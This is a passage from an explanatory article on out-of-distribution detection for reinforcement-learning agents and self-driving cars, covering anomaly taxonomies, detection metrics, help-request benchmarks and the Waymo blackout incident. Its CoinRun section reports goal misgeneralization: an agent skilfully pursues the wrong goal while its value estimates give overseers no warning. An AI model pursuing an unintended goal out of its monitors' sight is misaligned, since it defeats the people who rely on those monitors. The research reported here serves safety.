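# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed agents: sensory and semantic anomalies

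## What counts as out of distribution for an agent?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is recognising, while a machine-learning system is in use, that conditions differ from those it was trained in. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017. The early work dealt with classifiers. For example, a network that has learned ten kinds of object may label a photograph of an eleventh kind as one of the ten with high confidence.

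The problem is broader for agents, which are systems that repeatedly receive observations and choose actions that affect what they observe next. A program that steers a car is one example. An agent's sensors may give wrong readings, or the world may stop responding to its actions as it did in training. Most attempts to define these conditions come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that the field had no common understanding of what OOD means. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) reported in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that there was still no consensus.

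### The loop between agent and environment

At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ using a learned rule called its policy. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. For a self-driving car, the state includes its speed, the grip of its tyres and the positions of other vehicles. The observation is the output of its cameras and other sensors, and the action might be a turn of the steering wheel.

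The usual formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), written $(S, A, P, R)$. $S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ is the set of possible actions. The transition dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. $R(s, a)$ is the reward. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its future rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Some versions, including the one in Haider and colleagues, add a probability distribution over starting states.

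In the basic model, the agent observes the state itself. When it receives only an incomplete or distorted view, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

### A taxonomy built for classifiers

Reinforcement learning later borrowed its vocabulary for these shifts from the survey by Yang and colleagues. They describe a classifier's data by a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$, where $X$ is the input, such as an image, and $Y$ is its label. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, but not the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then runs at night. Semantic shift changes $P(Y)$, usually because new classes appear. New classes also look different, so a shift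 in $P(Y)$ also shifts $P(X)$.

Yang and colleagues used this distinction to group five tasks, which separate research communities had pursued under different names, as "generalized OOD detection". Anomaly detection flags any departure from what the designer has defined as normal. Its sensory branch detects covariate shift, and its semantic branch detects new classes. For example, a semantic detector that treats hotdogs as normal should flag steaks and cats. Novelty detection also detects new classes but treats the new items as material for further learning. Open set recognition must both detect new classes and sort familiar items into their correct classes. OOD detection in the narrow sense is largely the same as open set recognition but covers more kinds of learning task. Outlier detection has no training phase and picks the odd items out of a complete dataset.

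Most work on out-of-distribution detection for classifiers covers only semantic shift, where an input belongs to a class the model never learned. Even a robust classifier cannot name such a class, but a good one should recognize a dog in a dim or grainy picture, so flagging that picture would be a nuisance. Yang and colleagues made an exception for agents that play games, because designers do not expect these agents to transfer to other environments. They argued that "distribution" should refer to the inputs in this case, and that the model should decline to act in any environment other than the one it trained in.

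That exception does not define OOD, and two features of agents make it hard to define. First, observations have no labels. Haider and colleagues point out that an observation in a sequential task has no single correct answer, and many different policies can be equally good, so nobody can list the known classes and call everything else OOD. Second, an agent partly creates its own inputs. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that drives over a shelf because someone has moved it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, so one small change leads to a series of situations that training did not prepare it for. The distribution of an agent's inputs therefore depends on both its policy and its environment, and a change in either can shift it.

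### From corrupted sensors and altered physics to three definitions

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, defined their problem as detecting a change in the dynamics of a process over time. In their benchmark, the process is the stream of features that reaches the controller, and the anomalies are faults in that stream: random noise, a sensor that drops to zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, or a slowly growing drift. A broken sensor therefore counts as changed dynamics even if the physics stays the same. But according to Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Danesh and Fern's terminology did distinguish sensor-injected anomalies, which corrupt the observations, from dynamics-injected anomalies, which alter physical parameters of the simulator.

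Haider and colleagues defined "OOD" much more narrowly. They reasoned that classical methods for sensor noise already apply to most reinforcement-learning systems, so they reserved the term for what those methods miss. In their definition, samples from the training MDP are in distribution, and samples from a semantically perturbed version of it are OOD. A perturbation is semantic only if it changes the transition function. This excludes observation noise, which makes the environment partially observable but doesn't change its dynamics.

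Nasvytis and colleagues objected with the case of a self-driving car that learned to drive in normal conditions and runs into a heavy hailstorm. Ice adds noise to what the cameras deliver. It also makes the road slippery, so the same pressure on the brake now produces a longer slide. On Haider and colleagues' definition only the slippery road is OOD, and the corrupted camera has no name, although much of the earlier literature had been about exactly such faults. Danesh and Fern had names for both effects, but names that matched nothing in the rest of machine learning. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore adapted Yang and colleagues' terms and proposed three definitions:

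- Sensory anomaly detection is the task of identifying perturbations that change the observations the agent receives but leave the underlying dynamics of the environment unchanged. Such a perturbation may turn the MDP into a POMDP.
- Semantic anomaly detection is the task of identifying perturbations that change the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$.
- Generalized OOD detection is the task of identifying any type of anomaly in the environment, and so includes both of the above.

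| Work | Ice on the camera | Ice on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | sensor-injected anomaly | dynamics-injected anomaly |
| Haider and colleagues | covariate shift, not OOD | semantic perturbation, OOD |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | sensory anomaly | semantic anomaly |

In the environments that Nasvytis and colleagues built to test detectors, noise of the same size and pattern can produce either kind of anomaly, depending on where the simulator adds it. For a sensory anomaly, the environment computes the next state as usual, $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the simulator adds noise $n$ to what the agent receives, $o_{t+1} = s_{t+1} + n_{t+1}$. For a semantic anomaly, the simulator adds the noise to the state before the transition, $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t + n_t, a_t)$. Sensory noise disappears with each new reading, but the environment carries semantic noise forward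 because it has become part of the state.

The phrase "leaves the dynamics unchanged" means that the function $P$ stays the same, though the agent's path may still change. If ice on the lens makes the lane appear half a metre to the left, the car's position is unaffected until the policy steers by the faulty image. The car may then pass through positions it never reached in training, even though the physics of the road has not changed. Danesh and Fern make the same point about their benchmark, where altered sensor features change the controller's behaviour and therefore the rest of the trajectory.

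The parallel with classifiers is also looser than the shared vocabulary suggests. Suppose the input $x$ is the current state and action, and the label $y$ is the next state. Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays constant. A slippery road changes $p(y \mid x)$, because the same speed and braking lead to different outcomes. It need not produce a new "class" of outcome, since the car may well have skidded occasionally during training. Semantic anomalies in an agent's world are thus changes in the relationship between $x$ and $y$, and a detector that looks at one observation at a time may miss them.

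### Three meanings of "semantic anomaly"

Borrowing has given the term "semantic anomaly" several meanings. In Yang and colleagues' survey, it means an item from a new class. Hodge and colleagues' example of a car for the European market encountering a Chinese traffic sign fits this definition. In Nasvytis and colleagues' definitions, it means a change in the transition dynamics, such as ice on the road, which can occur without any unfamiliar object in sight.

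In robotics, *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) also applies the term to tricky combinations of observations that are each ordinary on their own. Its examples include Tesla cars whose driver-assistance system disengaged behind a truck carrying out-of-service traffic lights, and others that braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. The cars arguably recognized the objects correctly in both cases. In the first case, the relation between the light and the truck misled the car. In the paper's driving simulations, such scenes caused the car to stop in dangerous places, including the middle of intersections. Because the sensors and the physics were normal, monitors for these cases have to reason about what a scene means.

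From here on, "semantic anomaly" has the meaning that Nasvytis and colleagues gave it, a change in the transition dynamics, and familiar things in a misleading combination go by the name "contextual anomaly". (That label has a competitor too: Yang and colleagues mention contextual anomalies as a type common in time-series data, and leave them aside.)

### What the two-way split leaves out

Any part of an MDP can change, not just its transition function. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the starting states, the observation mechanism, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism as possible sources of a mismatch, alone or in combination. The definitions of Nasvytis and colleagues cover the observation mechanism and the transition dynamics.

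Rewards are the most obvious omission. Suppose the authorities lower the speed limit during hail. A self-driving car's cameras and tyres work as before, but what counts as good driving has changed. A monitor that compares observations and transitions with those from training would not detect this. It usually cannot track the reward either because, as Müller and colleagues note, computing a reward in deployment often requires human supervision or costly external monitoring.

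An unusual starting condition can put an agent out of distribution without causing a sensory or semantic anomaly. For example, a car that always began its training runs on level ground may one day start on a steep slope. The situation is unfamiliar, but nothing has perturbed the car's observations or dynamics. Prashant and colleagues base their categories on this difference between unfamiliar states and a changed environment. State-based OOD execution occurs when the agent reaches states that it met too seldom in training, or states where outcomes are so random that its choice of action hardly matters. Environment-based OOD execution occurs when the transition or reward function differs from that of training. They count perturbed inputs and outputs among the possible causes of environment-based OOD execution, so ice on the camera and ice on the road would probably both fall into that category.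 Compared with the division into sensory and semantic anomalies, theirs better describes an agent in unfamiliar states but is worse at distinguishing a faulty sensor from a changed world.

The definition covers changes in other agents' behaviour, but classifying those changes is harder. Müller and colleagues mention that a trained agent may encounter changes in how other road users drive. From the car's point of view, other drivers are part of the environment, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ already includes their habits. If they brake earlier in hail, the transition function changes and the definition applies. Nervous drivers and a slippery road then fall into the same category, although a car might respond to them quite differently. Faults in the agent's own actuators raise the same difficulty. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*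 (2026) lists action execution faults separately from changed dynamics, but a brake that delivers half the commanded force also changes where the car ends up, so it counts as a semantic anomaly under the two-way split.

Müller and colleagues suggest a formulation without the split, in which a hidden "context" determines both the transition dynamics and the observations. The detector has to establish whether the agent is acting in a familiar context. This formulation suits the hailstorm, where a single cause has two effects, but it gives less information about what has gone wrong.

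None of these schemes specifies how large a change must be to count as OOD. Haider and colleagues work with two extremes. After a minor perturbation, the policy should perform as well as before, so the detector need not raise an alarm. A severe perturbation degrades the agent's behaviour, and the detector should respond. Real hail falls somewhere between the two. Hodge and colleagues add that a condition can be OOD with respect to the model or to the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the car's developers claim that it is safe. The Chinese sign lies outside that domain. A rare European sign that appeared in only a handful of training images lies inside it but is still OOD for the model.

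### Scores, thresholds and delays

A detector assigns an anomaly score to an observation, a transition or a window of several steps, and a higher score means less resemblance to the training data. In Haider and colleagues' method, for instance, a learned model predicts the next state, and the score measures the prediction error. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, which the designers calibrate on held-out normal data.

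Suppose a car's detector produces the following invented scores over ten steps, and hail begins at step 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | hail | hail | hail | hail | hail |
| Score | 10 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 38 | 80 | 90 |

With the threshold at 50, no clear step raises an alarm, so the false positive rate, the share of normal cases that set off the detector, is zero. The first alarm comes at step 9, which gives a detection delay, the number of steps from the start of the anomaly to the alarm, of three. Lowering the threshold to 33 cuts the delay to one step because step 7 now triggers an alarm. But step 4 does too, which raises the false positive rate to one in five. If the car pulls over at its first alarm, this lower threshold makes it stop at step 4, before any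 hail has fallen.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. In the example, the hail step scores higher than the clear step in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. AUROC does not indicate where to set the threshold or how soon an alarm would come.

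Another common measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of normal cases that set off false alarms when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. With only five hail steps, 95% means all five, so the threshold must drop to 25. Steps 2 and 4 then set off false alarms, giving a rate of 40%. Papers on classifiers often report a measure with a nearly identical name but the roles reversed. Yang and colleagues treat the normal cases as the "positives", so the threshold lets 95% of normal cases pass, and the rate is the share of anomalies that also pass. In the example, a threshold just above 40 accepts every clear step and three of the five hail steps, so the rate is 60%.

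A detector's false positive rate can be measured per step or per episode (one complete run of the task), and for an agent the difference matters greatly. If each normal step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 87% of normal 200-step episodes would contain at least one. Nasvytis and colleagues calibrate the alarm rule of their detector, DEXTER, to a target false positive rate of 1% per episode. Danesh and Fern reported false alarm rates of roughly 3 to 7% for their baseline and judged them probably too high for many practical uses.

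Two conventions affect how to read Nasvytis and colleagues' results. First, they report whichever is larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, reasoning that unusually low scores may also reveal an anomaly. A baseline that Haider and colleagues list at 0.27 for minor disturbances in Cartpole, a simulated pole-balancing task, would therefore appear as 0.73, but a detector that raises alarms only on high scores would still have an AUROC of 0.27. Second, their average detection time counts a missed anomaly as if it were detected after the full length of the episode. A detector that responds after 10 steps in half of its 200-step episodes and never responds in the others would average 105 steps, although all its actual detections took 10.

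When an anomaly develops gradually, part of the measured detection delay is time in which there was almost nothing to detect. In one *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) test, the dynamics change over 200 steps, as they might when a joint loses its lubricant, and the first steps after the onset are nearly indistinguishable from normal ones. Scores can also rise without any anomaly. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the errors of learned models typically grow later in an episode, so comparing scores before and after the onset within one run can credit a detector for that drift. Haider et al. and Nasvytis et al. both start the anomaly at a random time and continue it until the episode ends. Late steps are therefore labeled anomalous more often than early ones, so the same drift could inflate their AUROC figures. A fairer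 comparison would use scores from anomaly-free runs at the same point in the episode.

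## Why detect every kind of shift, and at what cost?

Designers rarely know in advance which shift an agent will meet, and Nasvytis and colleagues define the detection problem to reflect this. A detector may learn from data collected during training, but it must then recognise an unknown environment within as few interactions as possible. Their detector, DEXTER, therefore computes a broad range of statistics from the stream of observations instead of a few that suit one disturbance. A narrower monitor can miss problems its designers did not anticipate, as when a monitor that checks only a car's cameras fails to detect worn brakes.

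A single event can also cause both kinds of anomaly, as the hailstorm did. A minor collision might knock a camera out of alignment and bend a wheel. If the monitor detects only the camera fault, the car may correct its images and keep driving with a bent wheel that pulls it to one side. A monitor that detects both could have the car park at the roadside, one of the contingency actions that Nasvytis and colleagues consider.

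### Safety claims and the operational design domain

Developers of safety-critical systems most often justify deploying them with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Hodge and colleagues explain that the claims in a safety case hold only within the operational design domain (ODD), which the developers define by describing the system and its environment. If a car's ODD excludes snow, its safety case does not cover driving in deep snow, even if the engineers expect the car to cope. A person or system therefore has to detect when the car leaves its ODD.

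Hodge and colleagues picture the possible conditions as regions. The largest, W, contains everything the system could meet in the real world. The ODD is a smaller region, C, inside W, and the trained model covers only part of C, called M. The conditions between the edge of M and the edge of C are ones that the developers undertook to handle but had too little data or faulty data for, like the rare European traffic sign. M also has holes, labelled B, where the training process fell short. For example, developers may choose the training settings that give the best overall score and end up with a model that never learned one particular sign.

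These gaps make it hard to rely on a single check. A car can compare the weather and its location with the written description of the ODD, but this will not reveal a gap inside C, where every stated condition is met. A detector that compares inputs with the training data can find conditions the data missed, but it is less likely to find the holes in M, because the training set contained examples of those. If a car's makers claim it can drive anywhere, C is as large as W, so every gap lies inside the domain.

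Designers also can't list every shift to watch for. Hodge and colleagues' examples include a camera mounting that works loose and vibrates, a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit, and more fog than anyone anticipated. Some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to collect data on, and designers may not fully know the environment when they build the system.

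### A competent agent with the wrong goal

The best-known evidence against relying on an agent's own uncertainty instead of adding a separate detector comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to run from the left side of a level past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, they put it in random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training.

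Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as if pursuing a different reward. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies, and argue that it could be more dangerous because a capable agent can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

The success rate alone can hide the problem, since an agent that just runs right will often bump into the coin. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

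Langosco and colleagues also examined how their agent estimated reward. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an "actor" to choose actions and a "critic" to estimate how much reward lies ahead. Across 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor's choices also did not match the critic's estimates. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. An operator watching the critic's estimates would have had no warning as the agent passed the coin.

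The agent saw the screen accurately, and its jumps worked as before. Only the starting arrangement had changed, so the moved coin is neither a sensory nor a semantic anomaly. It is closer to a contextual anomaly, in which a familiar object appears in a place that misleads the agent. Even a monitor that perfectly detected corrupted observations and altered dynamics would not have raised an alarm. CoinRun therefore supports detecting more kinds of anomaly than these two.

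Better training can prevent this particular failure. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But a designer has to realise that the coin's position might change before deciding to vary it, and detection is meant to catch the changes that nobody thought to include in training.

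### Agents that ask for help

If an agent could recognise that the coin had moved, it could ask for help before running past it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels and a second on levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second, acting as its supervisor, chose its next action.

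The researchers first let the agent ask when its action probabilities showed it was uncertain, for instance when even its preferred action had a low probability. They set the thresholds from percentiles recorded in training, so an agent with a threshold at the 20th percentile asks on 20% of steps in ordinary levels. It asked at nearly the same rate in the altered levels, so averaged over an episode, it was almost as certain there as in the levels it had mastered.

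Asking for help still earned more reward than never asking, but the agent rarely asked when it met the coin. It asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin should have been, after it had made its mistake.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that scores inputs by their distance from a compact cluster of training examples. It barely improved on action probabilities when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image, but its requests for help had no apparent connection with the coin. An agent that asked for help at random performed about as well as the Deep SVDD versions and significantly better than those using action probabilities. The researchers suspect that random requests helped because many came early, before the agent had gone wrong.

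To find out how much better the timing of help requests could be, they trained two decision rules directly on the altered levels, which a real deployment would seldom allow. Both did far better than all the other methods. The rule that received the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps, against 6.1%), and tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to lie. The image contained the necessary information, but the agent's representation had probably discarded it, since the agent could earn full reward during training without attending to the coin. Any monitor that relies only on such a representation will miss changes in features that the agent never learned to represent.

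Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the question to 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), an agent decides at every step whether to act or to let an expert act. It never works with the expert during training. Each step under the expert's control reduces the reward to

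$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is roughly the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the price of help. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that always hands over control earns about zero. The final score combines the results at several prices.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random was again surprisingly strong. Methods based on the agent's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. In 10 environments, a rule trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better than the best practical method, so practical methods could still improve a lot. The researchers advised practitioners to reconsider the assumption that complex OOD detection is always preferable when safety is at stake.

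The result is weaker evidence against OOD detection in general, because Deep SVDD was the only dedicated detector in the comparison and the score subtracts a penalty for using help from the reward. The test tasks all come from changed conditions, so a detector that correctly raised an alarm at every step would hand the whole task to the expert and incur the maximum penalty. An agent in YRC-Bench has to decide when help is worth the penalty, and knowing that its surroundings are unfamiliar is only partly enough to decide that.

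### Should harmless changes raise an alarm?

An older objection is that OOD detectors should ignore much of what they look for. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argued that an image classifier should be robust to changes such as camera artefacts and image compression, and should flag only changes in what matters for its task. ("Semantic" in their title refers to the meaning of an image, not to transition dynamics.) Common benchmarks tested whether a detector trained on photographs of objects could pick out house numbers, scenes or plain noise. Ahmed and Courville showed that very simple methods did reasonably well on these tests, and suspected that progress on them came partly from detecting the quirks of each dataset.

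Which shifts matter depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but not for one that recognises objects, because it is still a bed. Ahmed and Courville argue that wanting the object recogniser to be less sure of the bed in a kitchen amounts to wanting a biased model. They conclude that OOD detection is too broad to mean much without a stated context.

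The objection is stronger for agents, because they can respond to an alarm by stopping. Suppose a warehouse robot trained under white lamps moves to a building with yellow lamps and a slightly more slippery floor. If the robot works as well as before, an alarm only interrupts useful work. As agents get better at generalizing, they will handle more of the conditions that differ from training, so a detector that flags every difference will cause more pointless interruptions.

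A stricter version of the objection holds that an input should count as OOD only if the model being used fails on it. The same slippery floor would then be OOD for a robot that falls but not for one that keeps its footing. The agent's performance would also determine how large a change must be to count as OOD.

Failure often becomes apparent only when it is too late. The CoinRun agent passes the coin without stumbling, and the missing reward shows up only at the end of the episode. Researchers can grade a detector against failures once they know which episodes went badly, but a monitor has to decide while the episode is still running. A shift may also be harmless only for the moment. A scratched lens makes no difference on an empty road but may later hide a pedestrian. A car outside its ODD lacks the evidence that its safety case provides, even if it drives well.

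Ahmed and Courville's position is compatible with detecting changed dynamics. In one of their examples, a self-driving car meets a new type of vehicle that moves differently from those it knows. The car makes a dangerous decision because it does not recognise the vehicle as unfamiliar. Ahmed and Courville object to flagging changes that are irrelevant to the task, but how other vehicles move is relevant to driving.

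The case for detecting every kind of shift is therefore stronger than the case for stopping at each one. Hodge and colleagues expect developers to plan how the system will respond to an alert, including how to assess its impact. With such a plan, the robot's operators might only record the yellow lamps but slow the robot on the slippery floor.

### Most alarms can be false even with a good detector

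Rare anomalies make unnecessary interruptions more common than a detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 is anomalous, and that a detector catches 95% of anomalous episodes and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. In 100,000 episodes, 100 are anomalous and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 normal episodes. The probability that an alarm is real is

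$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} = \frac{95}{1{,}094} \approx 8.7\%.$$

The result depends heavily on how common anomalies are and on the false positive rate, as these invented cases show. The detector catches 95% of anomalies in each case.

| Anomalous episodes | False positive rate per episode | Real alarms in 100,000 episodes | False alarms in 100,000 episodes | Share of alarms that are real |
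|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

Harmless shifts further reduce the share of useful alarms. If only one in five anomalous episodes would have ended badly, 19 of the 1,094 alarms in the original example, or 1.7%, would warn of real trouble.

AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, does not account for how rare anomalies are. A detector that catches 95% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate has an AUROC of at least 0.94, whether anomalies make up half of all episodes or one in 10,000. Ahmed and Courville rejected AUROC because normal examples greatly outnumbered anomalies in their tests. They instead used measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are real.

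Whether 8.7% is acceptable depends on the consequences of each alarm. At that rate, an operator examines between 11 and 12 alarms for every real anomaly, which may be well worth doing if each takes a few seconds, but is much less attractive if every alarm stops a car in traffic.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

The cost of an alarm can also rise with the number of alarms. Danesh and colleagues list the fixed cost of help as a limitation of their benchmark, since real costs vary with time and circumstances. A fire at a San Francisco electricity substation on 20 December 2025 provided a test. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of how its driverless taxis coped, reports that the resulting power cut affected nearly one-third of the city and put out traffic lights along major roads.

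Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. Waymo does not describe the trigger for these requests as an OOD detector, but it serves a similar purpose. The company introduced the requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

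The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that just over 800 Waymo cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that the company had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Suppose all 70 were on duty and each could answer one request per minute. If 90 requests arrived every minute for 15 minutes, 20 more per minute than the assistants could handle, 300 cars would be waiting by the end. The last would wait more than four minutes, even with every assistant working at the usual speed.

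Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that there were 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

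The high share of cars that drove on suggests that most could physically handle the intersections. Their requests may still have been necessary, because a remote worker's answer may have prevented a mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Outsiders cannot easily check how overstretched the remote staff were. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic.

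Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to images of waiting robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request for help as a separate problem. A false positive rate measured one car at a time does not account for these jams.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company could now notify the whole fleet, so cars would not need to ask for help at each dark signal. One decision by Waymo can thus replace hundreds of identical requests, provided that it has anticipated the type of event. Campbell (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis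 get stuck*, that the company had again paused service in the city after several cars could not get through streets flooded by a storm.

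## How do detectors for changed observations differ from detectors for changed dynamics?

The two kinds of detector differ mainly in what they compare with the training data. An observation detector takes a single observation and scores how unusual it is. A dynamics detector takes a state, an action and the next state, and scores how far that next state is from a learned model's prediction. Ice on a car's camera produces strange images, which an observation detector can flag at once. On an icy road, the images and speeds may all be ordinary, but the brakes slow the car less than the model predicts, which a dynamics detector can flag.

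### Distance and density

The simplest observation detectors measure how far a reading lies from the average of the training data. Ordinary distance ignores the way sensors vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes it into account:

$$d^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Here $x$ is the observation, $\mu$ is the average observation in training, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each sensor's readings vary and how closely the readings of different sensors vary together.

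Suppose a car has two speed sensors. Each reading is a deviation from the car's average speed, with a standard deviation of 1, and the two sensors have a correlation of 0.9 because they measure the same thing. The formula becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}.$$

If normal readings follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, 99% of them have a squared distance below 9.2.

| Readings | Ordinary squared distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Above 9.2? |
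|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4.2 | no |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 20 | yes |

A car whose two speed sensors read (2, 2) is going fast, but the readings match. The readings (1, −1) are each closer to average, but together they are more anomalous, because in normal driving one sensor almost never reports a high speed while the other reports a low one. Checking each sensor separately would wrongly rank (2, 2) as the more anomalous pair.

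The Mahalanobis distance works best when normal data form a single cloud around the average. If a delivery van is usually either parked or travelling at 100 km/h, its average speed might be 50 km/h, and a reading of 50 would get the lowest possible score although the van hardly ever drives at that speed. Kernel density estimation avoids this problem by placing a small bump, the kernel $K$, on every training observation and adding up the bumps:

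$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The anomaly score is $-\log \hat p(x)$, so a reading far from all $n$ training observations scores high. The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps. If they are too wide, they fill the gap between parked and 100 km/h, and if they are too narrow, normal readings between two training examples look anomalous.

The number of features limits this method. In Danesh and Fern's benchmark, Cartpole, a simulated pole-balancing task, has four features, and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 28. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells for Cartpole and $10^{28}$ for Ant. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of Ant's cells, so almost every new observation has few close neighbours.

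### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder $f$ compresses an observation into a shorter code, and the decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the observation from that code. Designers train the pair on normal data and use the rebuilding error as the anomaly score:

$$z_t = \lVert x_t - g(f(x_t)) \rVert^2$$

An autoencoder's short code forces its networks to rely on regularities in the training data. An autoencoder trained on images of clear roads may reconstruct lane markings and cars well but blur or erase frost on the lens. This makes autoencoders practical for images, where the distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether a scene is familiar.

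The method assumes that networks trained only on normal data will reconstruct other data badly, but *OOD-RL-Bench* warns that a sufficiently expressive autoencoder can also reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs with little error. Larger networks reconstruct normal images better but may make the detector worse.

### The agent's own uncertainty

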